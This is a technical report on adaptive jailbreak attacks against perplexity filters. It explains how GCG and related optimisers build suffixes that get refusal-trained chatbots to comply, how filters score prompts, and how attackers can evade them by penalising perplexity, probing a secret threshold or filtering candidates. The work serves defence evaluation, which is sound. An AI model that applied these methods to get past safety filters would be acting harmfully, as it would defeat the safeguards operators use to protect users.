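# Adaptive attacks on perplexity filters: telling adaptation to a defence from a stronger attack

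## How jailbreak suffixes and perplexity filters work

A perplexity filter measures how statistically unlikely the text of a prompt is and blocks the prompt from reaching a chatbot's model if the figure exceeds a threshold. Chatbot operators want such filters to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. People write some jailbreaks as role-play scenarios. Others come from an optimiser, a program that searches for a string of text that stops the model from refusing. These strings tend to look like random typing, and a language model assigns such text a very low probability, so the filter catches it easily.

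In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known optimiser, a search method that much later work builds on. In August, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) proposed using perplexity to detect that optimiser's output. Attackers then wrote searches that took the filter into account, and several of these got past it. These successes are harder to interpret than they seem, because the designers of the newer attacks had often both fitted them to the filter and made them better at breaking a model with no filter. Separating the effects of these two changes requires a fairly exact picture of how the attack and the filter work.

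### Tokens, refusals and the suffix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into these tokens, and the model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A chatbot writes its reply by choosing a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. The probability of token $x_i$ given everything before it is usually written $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, and the probability of a longer stretch is the product of these terms. The attack uses the probabilities of the tokens in the reply, while the filter uses those of the tokens in the prompt.

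In refusal training, developers use example answers and human ratings to further train a model so that it is likely to respond to a harmful request with a refusal. The model can still produce the compliant answer, but the first words of that answer become improbable. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds after the unchanged request to make those first words probable again.

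### GCG, step by step

Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs a model whose weights the attacker can read. The attacker writes the request and adds a placeholder suffix, which is a row of exclamation marks by default in the published code. The program then improves the suffix one token at a time.

The search needs a number to push down. The attacker fixes the opening of a compliant reply, along the lines of "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and defines the loss as

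$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. If the model gives that opening a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9; at a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. The loss depends only on the opening, on the assumption that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. The opening restates the request because, with only "Sure" as the target, the search could settle on a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke, which would lower the loss without getting the original request answered.

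GCG then has to choose a token to change. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of, say, 30,000 allow 600,000 different single swaps, and computing the exact loss for each one takes a run of the model. GCG instead estimates the effect of each swap. It represents each suffix token as a vector with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding vocabulary token stood at that position. One backward pass through the network gives the estimates for all 20 positions, and the program keeps the 256 best-ranked replacements for each position, 5,120 in all.

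These estimates are crude because a gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. GCG therefore draws 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and runs the model on each altered prompt to compute its true loss. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and repeats the process with a new gradient. In the algorithm as published, the best suffix in the batch replaces the current one even if its loss is higher.

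The standard budget is a 20-token suffix and 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trial prompts on one model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 513,000 model evaluations for a run against two models. This equals 500 steps on each model, with 512 trials and one gradient calculation per step.

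The usual measure of how well an attack works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it gets a compliant answer. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests and reached an ASR of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models from 2023. An older method, AutoPrompt, reached 95% and 45% when they ran it on the same loss with the same number of steps and trials. On a harder task, forcing Vicuna to output one exact string, their method succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%. The methods differ mainly in that AutoPrompt picks one position in advance at each step and tries replacements only there, a seemingly small difference that was enough to produce these gaps. The tests involved no filter, so the gaps are differences in attack strength, which is how often an attack succeeds on the undefended model, given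 its search method, starting prompt and budget.

### Why the result is gibberish, and two attacks called AutoDAN

GCG's loss does not reward readable text. In each of its 500 rounds, the program picks the tested token that most increases the probability of the target opening, even if that token is a fragment of computer code or half a foreign word.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, explain why an attacker would struggle to get readable text from this kind of search, even if they wanted it. Changing an early word can alter the sense of everything after it, whereas changing a pixel leaves the rest of an image looking the same. The number of natural continuations also varies. Many tokens read naturally after "by", but after "by inject" almost only "ing" does, and any other token ruins the sentence however much it helps the attack. A program that swaps single tokens in a string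 of fixed length will therefore rarely produce a readable one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, likewise attribute the gibberish to GCG's gradient-guided search over tokens.

Two groups published different attacks under the name "AutoDAN" in October 2023. The name alludes to "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten jailbreaks. The attack of Zhu and colleagues uses gradients to write a new suffix from scratch, one token at a time from left to right. The attack of Liu and colleagues is a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreak prompts, recombines their sentences and words, and keeps the variants that score best. Because those prompts already work, some of its success may come from them rather than from the search. If a results table lists only "AutoDAN", readers have to check the citation to know which attack was used.

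### PRS: a template and random search

A second optimiser, often used in tests of perplexity filters, needs no gradients. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes the attack, PRS for short (prompt plus random search). The attacker inserts the request into a long handwritten template that instructs the model to begin with a given opening and steers it away from its usual refusal. A suffix of 25 tokens follows. At each iteration, the program changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and keeps the change only if the log-probability of the target opening rises, which is the same as the loss falling. The search runs for up to 10,000 iterations and needs only that log-probability from the model. Much of the attack's strength comes from the template, which succeeded on every request on GPT-3.5 Turbo without any search.

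### Perplexity

Perplexity condenses the token probabilities of a text into one number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page from the company that hosts many open models, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of $t$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, which average 1.50. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 4.5, so each token is on average about as hard to predict as a fair draw among four or five options. If the last token instead had a probability of 0.0001, its negative logarithm would be 9.21, the average would rise to 3.40, and the perplexity would be about 30.

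One odd token multiplied the perplexity by more than six only because the text is so short. In a forty-token text, the same replacement would raise it by about a fifth.

Jain and colleagues describe log-perplexity as an average, but the formula they print is a sum that isn't divided by the number of tokens. A sum grows with length, so a filter that used it would block any long prompt, even an ordinary one. The rule their filter actually uses to pass or block a prompt does divide by the length.

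Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which only partly overlaps with how readable or sensible it is. Alon and Kamfonas found that requests followed by GCG's starting row of exclamation marks scored below 18, lower than most prose, because after a few exclamation marks the most likely next token is another one. Readable text can also score high. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137, "This film is bad" about 237, and "This film is goodd", with one doubled letter, 1,045.

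### From a score to a filter

The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold $T$. Because perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, an ordinary request can partly mask a high-perplexity suffix. Suppose a request has 20 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 4 (a perplexity of about 55), and the suffix after it has 20 tokens with an average of 10 (a perplexity of about 22,000). The whole prompt then averages 7, which is a perplexity of about 1,100. That is still high, but it is a twentieth of the suffix's perplexity, and a longer request would lower it further.

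A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and blocking the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. The version by Jain and colleagues uses windows of ten tokens. In the example, the two windows over the suffix would each score about 22,000, because they contain no tokens from the request to lower the score. Some filters cut the prompt into separate chunks, and others slide the window along it.

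The designer also has to choose the model that supplies the probabilities. Jain and colleagues use the defended model itself, which gives self-perplexity; Alon and Kamfonas use GPT-2 regardless of the chatbot. *LatentBreak* (2025) classifies detectors by whether they use average or windowed perplexity and whether they score with the defended model or a separate one. It also notes that models differ in how clearly a suffix stands out in their probabilities. A threshold tuned for one scoring model is a poor guide to the right threshold for another. This lack of comparability is one reason *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses counts of adjacent token pairs instead of a neural network.

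Lowering a perplexity filter's threshold blocks more attacks but also more ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests assembled by Zou and colleagues. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any window in those requests. Every AdvBench request therefore passes when it carries no suffix. This is acceptable because refusal training has to handle the plain request, while the filter only has to detect the suffix. However, the one request with the most unusual text determines the threshold for every prompt. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attacks on models that grade other models' answers, instead sets the threshold for a ten-token sliding window to keep false alarms on unattacked text within 5%.

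A filter's benign pass rate is the share of ordinary text it lets through. Jain and colleagues measured it on instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests for testing chatbots, using five models of about seven billion parameters to score the prompts. On average, the whole-prompt filter passed 93.71% and the windowed filter 91.13%, but the difference varied widely between models. With Guanaco, switching from whole prompts to windows lowered the pass rate from 94.29% to 83.85%, while with ChatGLM the windowed filter passed more prompts than the whole-prompt filter.

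Whether blocking 6% of innocent prompts is a lot depends on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack and the filter catches every one, it still blocks about six innocent prompts for each attack it stops. Jain and colleagues judged that losing one benign query in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing suspicious prompts to further defences instead of discarding them. An attack's success rate against a filter also means little without the benign pass rate, because a filter can look strong with a threshold too low for any operator to use, or weak with one so high that it flags almost nothing.

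### The filter of Alon and Kamfonas

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG in its default form against Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful objectives. The run took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor and produced 1,407 prompts. They added 79 handwritten jailbreaks from a public collection and, for comparison, about 175,000 ordinary prompts from conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension sets, instruction sets and code searches. They then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt.

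Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that no longer carried the starting exclamation marks were above 200. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words and short phrases, along with mathematics, program code, misspellings and text that was not in English. The sentence about the "goodd" film would have failed a threshold of 1,000. A few one-word messages, such as "yes" and "continue", yielded no perplexity value.

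Length offered a way out. A GCG prompt consists of a full request plus a long suffix, so it is never very short, whereas the ordinary prompts with enormous perplexities usually were. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on just two features, perplexity and number of tokens, using LightGBM, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. They compared it with plain thresholds on held-out prompts by the F2 score, which in terms of counts is

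$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

with $TP$ for attacks caught, $FN$ for attacks missed and $FP$ for ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. A missed attack weighs as much as four false alarms.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

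The best single threshold was 997, so the middle row is about as good as plain perplexity gets on these data. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 genuine suffix prompts in the test set. According to the paper's text, every miss was a handwritten jailbreak, but its results list four suffix prompts among the misses. The scores also allow a rough estimate of false alarms among the test set's 26,000 or so ordinary prompts. With four misses, an F2 of 99.1% leaves room for the classifier to have wrongly flagged about one ordinary prompt. The threshold of 400, if it caught nearly every suffix, must have wrongly flagged about 270, or one in a hundred.

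The figure of one in a hundred is hardly comparable with the six in a hundred that Jain and colleagues report for their whole-prompt filter, because the scoring models, thresholds and ordinary text all differ. Alon and Kamfonas drew two thirds of their ordinary text from a single set of training instructions, and they list the lack of a realistic mix of user prompts among their limitations.

The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, because people write fluent text and GPT-2 gives fluent text low perplexity. An attacker would therefore want a machine-generated prompt with the statistics of a handwritten one, so that the classifier misses it too.

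Perplexity filters are still in use. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two such tests in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. One relates a prompt's length to its perplexity, and the other measures the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end. Both take their probabilities from a larger version of GPT-2. The sample configuration sets the threshold for the second test at 1845.65.

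Alon and Kamfonas classified prompts as attacks by their purpose, whether or not they would have broken any model, so their figures are detection rates and don't directly measure the ASR that remains with the filter in place. All their suffixes came from a filter-blind attack, which runs as if no filter existed. They expected lower perplexities if someone reconfigured GCG with the filter in mind. Jain and colleagues had already done this by adding a perplexity term to the loss.

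## What makes an attack adaptive: the lesson of image detectors

The idea of adding a detector's score to an attack's loss comes from research on image classifiers, and it was six years old when Jain and colleagues tried it on a perplexity filter. An attacker can make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees little or no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. By 2017, attempts to make networks label such pictures correctly had largely failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past all ten of the detectors they tested, which came from seven papers.

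### One detector, worked through

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first has zero knowledge and attacks the plain classifier, unaware that there is a detector. The second has perfect knowledge and can read the detector's parameters. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. For prompts, the first attacker's attack corresponds to a filter-blind attack, and the other two attackers' attacks are filter-aware.

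All three start from the same basic attack, which looks for a picture $x'$ close to the original $x$ by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term is the squared distortion, which measures how much the pixel values have changed. The second, $\ell$, falls as the classifier scores the attacker's chosen wrong label higher relative to the other labels. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the program finds its value by trial.

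One of the ten detectors, by Feinman and colleagues, uses kernel density estimation to compare the values in the network's last hidden layer, just before the final scores, with those for training pictures that have the same label. A real 7 produces values close to those of many other 7s, so its density is high. A 3 altered to pass for a 7 may produce values unlike those of any real 7, and the detector flags it if its density is below a threshold. A perplexity filter applies the same principle to text.

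On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the detector caught the output of the basic attack. Carlini and Wagner then gave the attack a second loss term:

$$\ell_2(x') = \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\ 0)$$

The negative logarithm of the density is large for an untypical picture. They set $\epsilon$ to the median of that quantity over the training pictures, so the term reaches zero once the altered picture looks more typical than half of the real ones, and stays there if the picture becomes more typical still. They ran the attack in two phases. The first ignored the detector and produced a picture that fooled the classifier. The second started from that picture and minimised both terms, with its own value of $c$.

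The resulting pictures passed the detector, but their average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice something odd. Even an attacker who had only the 5% of the training pictures that the defender had left out could build a substitute detector and succeed at the same distortion. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack needed no adaptation, because 80% of the altered pictures had a higher density than their originals.

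Some of the other detectors also failed against attacks that weren't adapted to them. One by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of the pictures made by two older, simpler attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's basic attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. This attack, too, was run without knowledge of the detector, so the drop is due entirely to the attack's greater strength.

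Adapting an attack can also go wrong. A second detector by Feinman and colleagues runs the network many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first tried a loss modelled on one that had worked against earlier detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the pictures. They found that no value of $c$ suited the search because of the way the detector's score entered the loss. They then used a second loss, designed to make every network in a sample of the randomly thinned networks give the wrong label, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first loss, the detector would have looked fairly robust, and they could truthfully have reported testing it with an adaptive attack.

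### When the two goals conflict

Attackers usually pursue both goals at once by minimising a sum, $\mathcal{L} + \lambda g$. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, $g$ is the detector's score, which is below zero when the picture passes, and $\lambda$ is a weight. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that this often fails because the sum can fall while one of its parts gets worse. They describe a problem they call perturbation waste, in which the search may use up the permitted distortion on lowering $g$ for a picture that already passes the detector, while the classifier still labels it correctly.

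For example, suppose a picture has two adjustable pixels, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is $(1, 0)$ and the gradient of $g$ is $(-2, 1)$. Raising the first pixel raises $\mathcal{L}$ and lowers $g$, so the goals conflict. With $\lambda = 1$, the summed gradient is $(-1, 1)$, and a step against it raises the first pixel and lowers the second by one unit each. The detector's score falls by 3 and the classifier's loss rises by 1. The sum falls by 2, but the picture is further from fooling the classifier.

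A smaller weight would help, but the usable range in this example is narrow. The detector's score rises if $\lambda$ is below 0.4, and the classifier's loss rises if it is above 0.5. The gradients also change as the picture changes, so a weight that works at the start of the search may not work by the end.

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. In selective gradient descent, each step follows only the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ if the classifier does not yet give the wanted label, and only the gradient of $g$ if it does. This avoids using distortion on a goal already met, but the steps can undo each other. In the toy example, a step that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ by 1 raises $g$ by 2. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore first removes the part of the chosen gradient that lies along the other one. This changes $(1, 0)$ to $(0.2, 0.4)$, and a step against the new vector lowers $\mathcal{L}$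 by 0.2 instead of 1 but, to a first approximation, leaves $g$ unchanged.

They tried these methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary pictures. The table gives the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

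| What the detector relies on | Designers' own evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy weaknesses planted in the network | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hidden-layer activity | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement between two classifiers | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

When Bryniarski and colleagues allowed changes of 0.031, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, so the detectors clearly don't stop these attacks. It is less clear how much the new update rules contributed, because they did not run a well-tuned summed loss for comparison and the first column comes from the designers' papers. Part of the gain may come simply from a more competent attack. The orthogonal version isn't always better, either, since in the second row it did less than half as well as the simpler method.

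### What counts as adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the definition that fits filters most directly. An adaptive attack is built after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the designers change the defence after testing it, an attack on the old version no longer counts, and the attacker may build a new one. Athalye and colleagues applied this standard to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and got past six completely and one in part.

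Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, keep these conditions and put more of the burden on the defence's designers, who should ask what attacks could possibly defeat it and then show that they all fail. They also hold attackers to the threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size, a successful attack that uses a larger change may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe adaptive attacks as ones designed for a given defence, and are stricter about what that excludes. They don't count an attack as adaptive when someone designed it for an earlier defence and reuses it unchanged against a new one.

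This rules out the most common shortcut, which is to run the best published attack with its default settings. As Carlini and colleagues point out, its developers chose those settings using the defences that existed at the time, so the attack may do badly against a new defence for reasons that a small change would fix. For example, GCG's default output fails a perplexity filter, but that doesn't show that no prompt could both pass the filter and break the model.

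Even defences that had been tested with adaptive attacks often proved weaker than claimed. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published at the main machine-learning conferences. By their count, nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation, though they found none in at least three cases. They reduced accuracy under attack to well below what the designers had claimed for all thirteen. The designers had often reused an attack made for an earlier defence, or written a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded. In one case, an image had to satisfy only the detector for the label the classifier gave it, but the designers' loss rewarded a high score from any detector except the true label's. A loss aimed at the correct detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%, with 5% of ordinary images flagged.

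Two of the thirteen cases show how widely the use of the word "adaptive" varies. One defence combined several networks trained to differ in their wrong answers, and its designers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size of the same standard attack and got 26%. Raising the number of iterations from 10 to 250 lowered accuracy to 10%, and making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%. A different standard attack, also repeated, reduced it to zero. The designers' attack had stopped too soon, and none of the later attacks made use of how the defence worked.

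The other defence, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other pictures and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its designers had reported about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack that averaged several separately computed alterations. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending step, so their attack did use the defence's mechanism. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without blending.

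The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn why an attack succeeded, but hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a defence is secure, since both evaluations were wrong. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand and cannot automate them. Five years later, a study of twelve language-model defences returned to the question of how to attack defences properly.

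### Adapting to a perplexity filter

For a fluency filter, the definition first requires that the operator has fixed which model supplies the probabilities, whether the filter scores the whole prompt or windows of it, and where the threshold lies. An attacker may know any of these details. The attacker may also be able to submit a prompt and see whether it passes, and possibly its score.

It's safer to evaluate a perplexity filter as if the attacker knew its threshold, even if the operator keeps it secret. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if everything about it is public except a small secret such as a key. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A threshold is easy to replace, but it is hard to protect from extraction if attackers can tell when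 a prompt has been blocked. An attacker who knows the scoring model can prepare harmless texts of known perplexity and submit them one at a time, halving the range of possible thresholds with each. Ten such texts would narrow a threshold between 200 and 2,000 to an interval of about two.

The attacker can use this knowledge at different points in the search, most obviously in the loss, by adding a penalty for perplexity. This is another summed loss, and it has the same difficulty, because the token that most helps the target opening is often an unlikely one. It can also lead to a counterpart of perturbation waste. If the threshold is 1,000, a prompt with a perplexity of 900 passes, and a penalty that keeps rewarding lower perplexity sacrifices success for fluency that the filter doesn't require. A term like Carlini and Wagner's, which drops to zero once the input is typical enough, would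 avoid that. Orthogonal steps are harder to apply to prompts because they assume small continuous changes, while prompts change by whole tokens.

The attacker can also leave the loss unchanged and discard every candidate token change that would put the prompt over the filter's threshold. The search then optimises only one quantity, so there is no weight to tune. But the attacker needs access to the scoring model, or at least the filter's decision on each of a great many candidates.

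A third place an attacker can adapt to the filter is the starting text. If the starting text has a perplexity well below the filter's threshold, the search can add some unlikely tokens and still pass. Adaptation is hardest to tell from a stronger attack here, because a fluent starting text may itself be a jailbreak, as the template in PRS is.

Finally, the attacker can run an unmodified attack many times and submit only the results that pass. If one successful suffix in twenty scores below the threshold, twenty independent successes give a 64% chance that at least one is usable, but they take twenty times as much computation as one. The attacker only needs to know whether the filter passes or blocks each prompt, and the search is the same as in a filter-blind attack. The attack still counts as filter-aware because the attacker uses the filter's feedback to choose which prompt to use.

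### Separating adaptation from strength

To tell whether adaptation or a stronger attack produced a result, an evaluation has to vary the two separately. This takes four measurements under the filter, with a weaker and a stronger attack each run in a filter-blind and a filter-aware version. The two versions of each attack should have the same search method, starting text and budget, so that they differ only in whether they use knowledge of the filter. Each attack also needs a run with no filter, because "weaker" and "stronger" refer to how well the attacks do without it. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking an undefended version of a model anyway, to check that the attack works at all.

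The figures in this table are invented to show how the comparison works; the experiments on the bigram filter supply real ones.

| Attack | No filter | Filter-blind, under the filter | Filter-aware, under the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Stronger | 90% | 10% | 80% |

A paper that introduces the stronger filter-aware attack and compares it with the weaker filter-blind one will report a rise from 5% to 80%. The whole rise can't be credited to adaptation, because adaptation alone takes the weaker attack only to 25%, while strength alone takes the filter-blind attack only to 10%. These separate gains account for 25 of the 75 points. The other 50 appear only when both changes are present, and there is no neutral way to divide them. Adaptation is credited with 20 points if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second. A reader who sees only the 5% and 80% figures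 can't tell that this problem exists.

It also helps to have a number for how far adaptation undoes the work of a filter. Call the attack's success without the filter $U$, the success of its filter-blind version under the filter $B$, and that of its filter-aware version under the filter $A$. The recovered share is then

$$R = \frac{A - B}{U - B}$$

The measure is the attack success that the filter-aware version recovered, divided by the success that the filter removed. In the invented table, the weaker attack recovers 20 of 35 points, or 57%, and the stronger one recovers 70 of 80, or 88%. This report introduces the measure to compare experiments, and it is not an established metric.

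The recovered share can be calculated from real data for Mixup Inference, although that defence isn't a filter. If every wrongly labelled picture counts as a success, $U$ is 57.5%. An attack that ignored the blending left accuracy at 63.4%, so $B$ is 36.6%. The designers' adaptive attack succeeded about 43% of the time, recovering roughly 31% of the lost success. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded 56.1% of the time, recovering 93%. Since the defence was the same in both cases, the recovered share depends on how well someone adapted the attack, and a low value is weak evidence that a filter is hard to evade. The runs behind these figures may also have used different numbers of steps and different step sizes, in which case some of the 93% comes from a stronger attack rather than from adaptation.

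A value above 100% would make that suspicion much stronger. It means the filter-aware version succeeds more often under the filter than the original does without it, so something besides evasion must have improved. A negative value means the filter-aware version succeeds less often than the original when both face the filter.

If the filter removes nothing, $U$ equals $B$ and the share is undefined. The share is nearly useless when $U$ and $B$ are close. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 requests without the filter and 58 with it, one extra success moves the share by 50 percentage points. A report should therefore always give the three success rates alongside the share.

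The share also doesn't show how many trials an attack needed. Two attacks may each recover 80%, one with the same number of trials as the filter-blind version and the other with fifty times as many. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether a filter can withstand a determined attacker. But extra trials make an attack stronger, so an experiment that gives them only to the filter-aware version changes both the attack's strength and whether it is designed around the filter.

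## The first test, 2023: adding perplexity to the attack's loss

In September 2023, less than two months after Zou and colleagues released GCG, Jain and colleagues published experiments testing which standard defences for image classifiers would also protect chatbots. The perplexity filter was among the simplest they tried. They tested it first against the original GCG, then against versions they had modified to evade the filter.

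The suffixes came from running GCG with default settings on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. Jain and colleagues tested them on those two models and on three others of about the same size, Falcon-7B-Instruct, MPT-7B-Chat and ChatGLM-6B. Each model computed the perplexity of the prompts it received, and the filter thresholds let every plain AdvBench request through.

### GCG without changes

With no filter, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco, 79% to Vicuna, 70% to Falcon, 12% to MPT and 4% to ChatGLM. At most 1% of these prompts passed either filter on any model.

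The 70% for Falcon is misleading. In another experiment in the same paper, Falcon complied with 78% of the requests when they had no suffix, so the attack made it slightly less compliant. Vicuna complied with about 5% of plain requests and Guanaco with 31%. Since plain requests also pass the filter, a filter-aware attack is worth running only if it beats the model's compliance rate on plain requests.

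Small differences between these figures mean little. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of 29 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer that ends with a warning about the law as a failure. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the same kind of phrase matching agreed with human judgements 74% of the time.

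### A penalty for perplexity

To adapt GCG to the filter, Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is GCG's usual loss, which falls as the compliant opening becomes more likely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$ falls as the prompt becomes more predictable. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary GCG. With $\alpha = 1$ the search optimises only for predictable text. Attacks on text had used such penalties before, and *FLRT* (2024), a paper on fluent jailbreaks, lists an example from 2022.

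The ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ sets how much the target loss can rise for each unit drop in the perplexity loss before the combined loss gets worse. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the ratio is one ninth, so a token swap that lowers the perplexity loss by 0.9 lowers the combined loss only if it raises the target loss by less than 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the ratio is 1.5, so the same swap can raise the target loss by up to 1.35, which would make the compliant opening almost four times less likely.

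Jain and colleagues listed six weights for the perplexity term (0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1) and measured the attack's success on 100 AdvBench requests. At 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Success dropped quickly as the weight rose, and soon fell below the success rate of requests sent without a suffix.

It is less clear how bad the result at 0.1 was. The paper describes 0.1 as the largest weight before the attack becomes ineffective, but then describes the attack at that weight as about as effective as no attack. The average ASR at 0.1 was 32%, which is no better than plain requests achieve on Guanaco but would be a large improvement on the 5% they achieve on Vicuna. The sentence that reports the average doesn't name the models it covers.

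The penalty also suited the whole-prompt filter better than the windowed one. Suppose the windowed filter blocks any prompt containing a window whose average negative log-probability is above 7, and a 20-token suffix fills two windows. The filter would block a suffix whose windows average 4 and 8 but pass one whose windows both average 6. A penalty on the overall average is the same for both suffixes, so it does not steer the search towards fixing the worse window. An attacker adapting to the windowed filter would penalise the highest window average instead. Jain and colleagues describe only one perplexity term and report the same attack against both filters, so the low pass rate against the windowed filter partly reflects a penalty on a different quantity from the one it checks.

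### Shortening the suffix

Their second adaptation was to shorten the suffix. This helps against a whole-prompt filter because the request then makes up more of the average. In the earlier example, the 20-token request averages 4 and the suffix averages 10. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 lowers the prompt's perplexity from about 1,100 to about 400, and cutting it to 5 lowers it to about 180. Shortening can also help against a windowed filter if the suffix is shorter than the window, because it then shares its window with ordinary words.

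Jain and colleagues kept the penalty at 0.1 and compared three lengths against a filter with ten-token windows.

| Suffix length | ASR, ignoring the filter | Prompts that passed the windowed filter | Most that could have done both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 27% |

The last column is an upper bound, because the paper reports success and passing separately and an attacker needs both on the same prompt. The true figures could be much lower if the prompts that passed were mostly those in which the search had improved fluency by making the target opening less likely, or near the bound if some requests were easy enough for the search to satisfy both terms of the loss. A recovered share for the windowed filter is therefore impossible to calculate.

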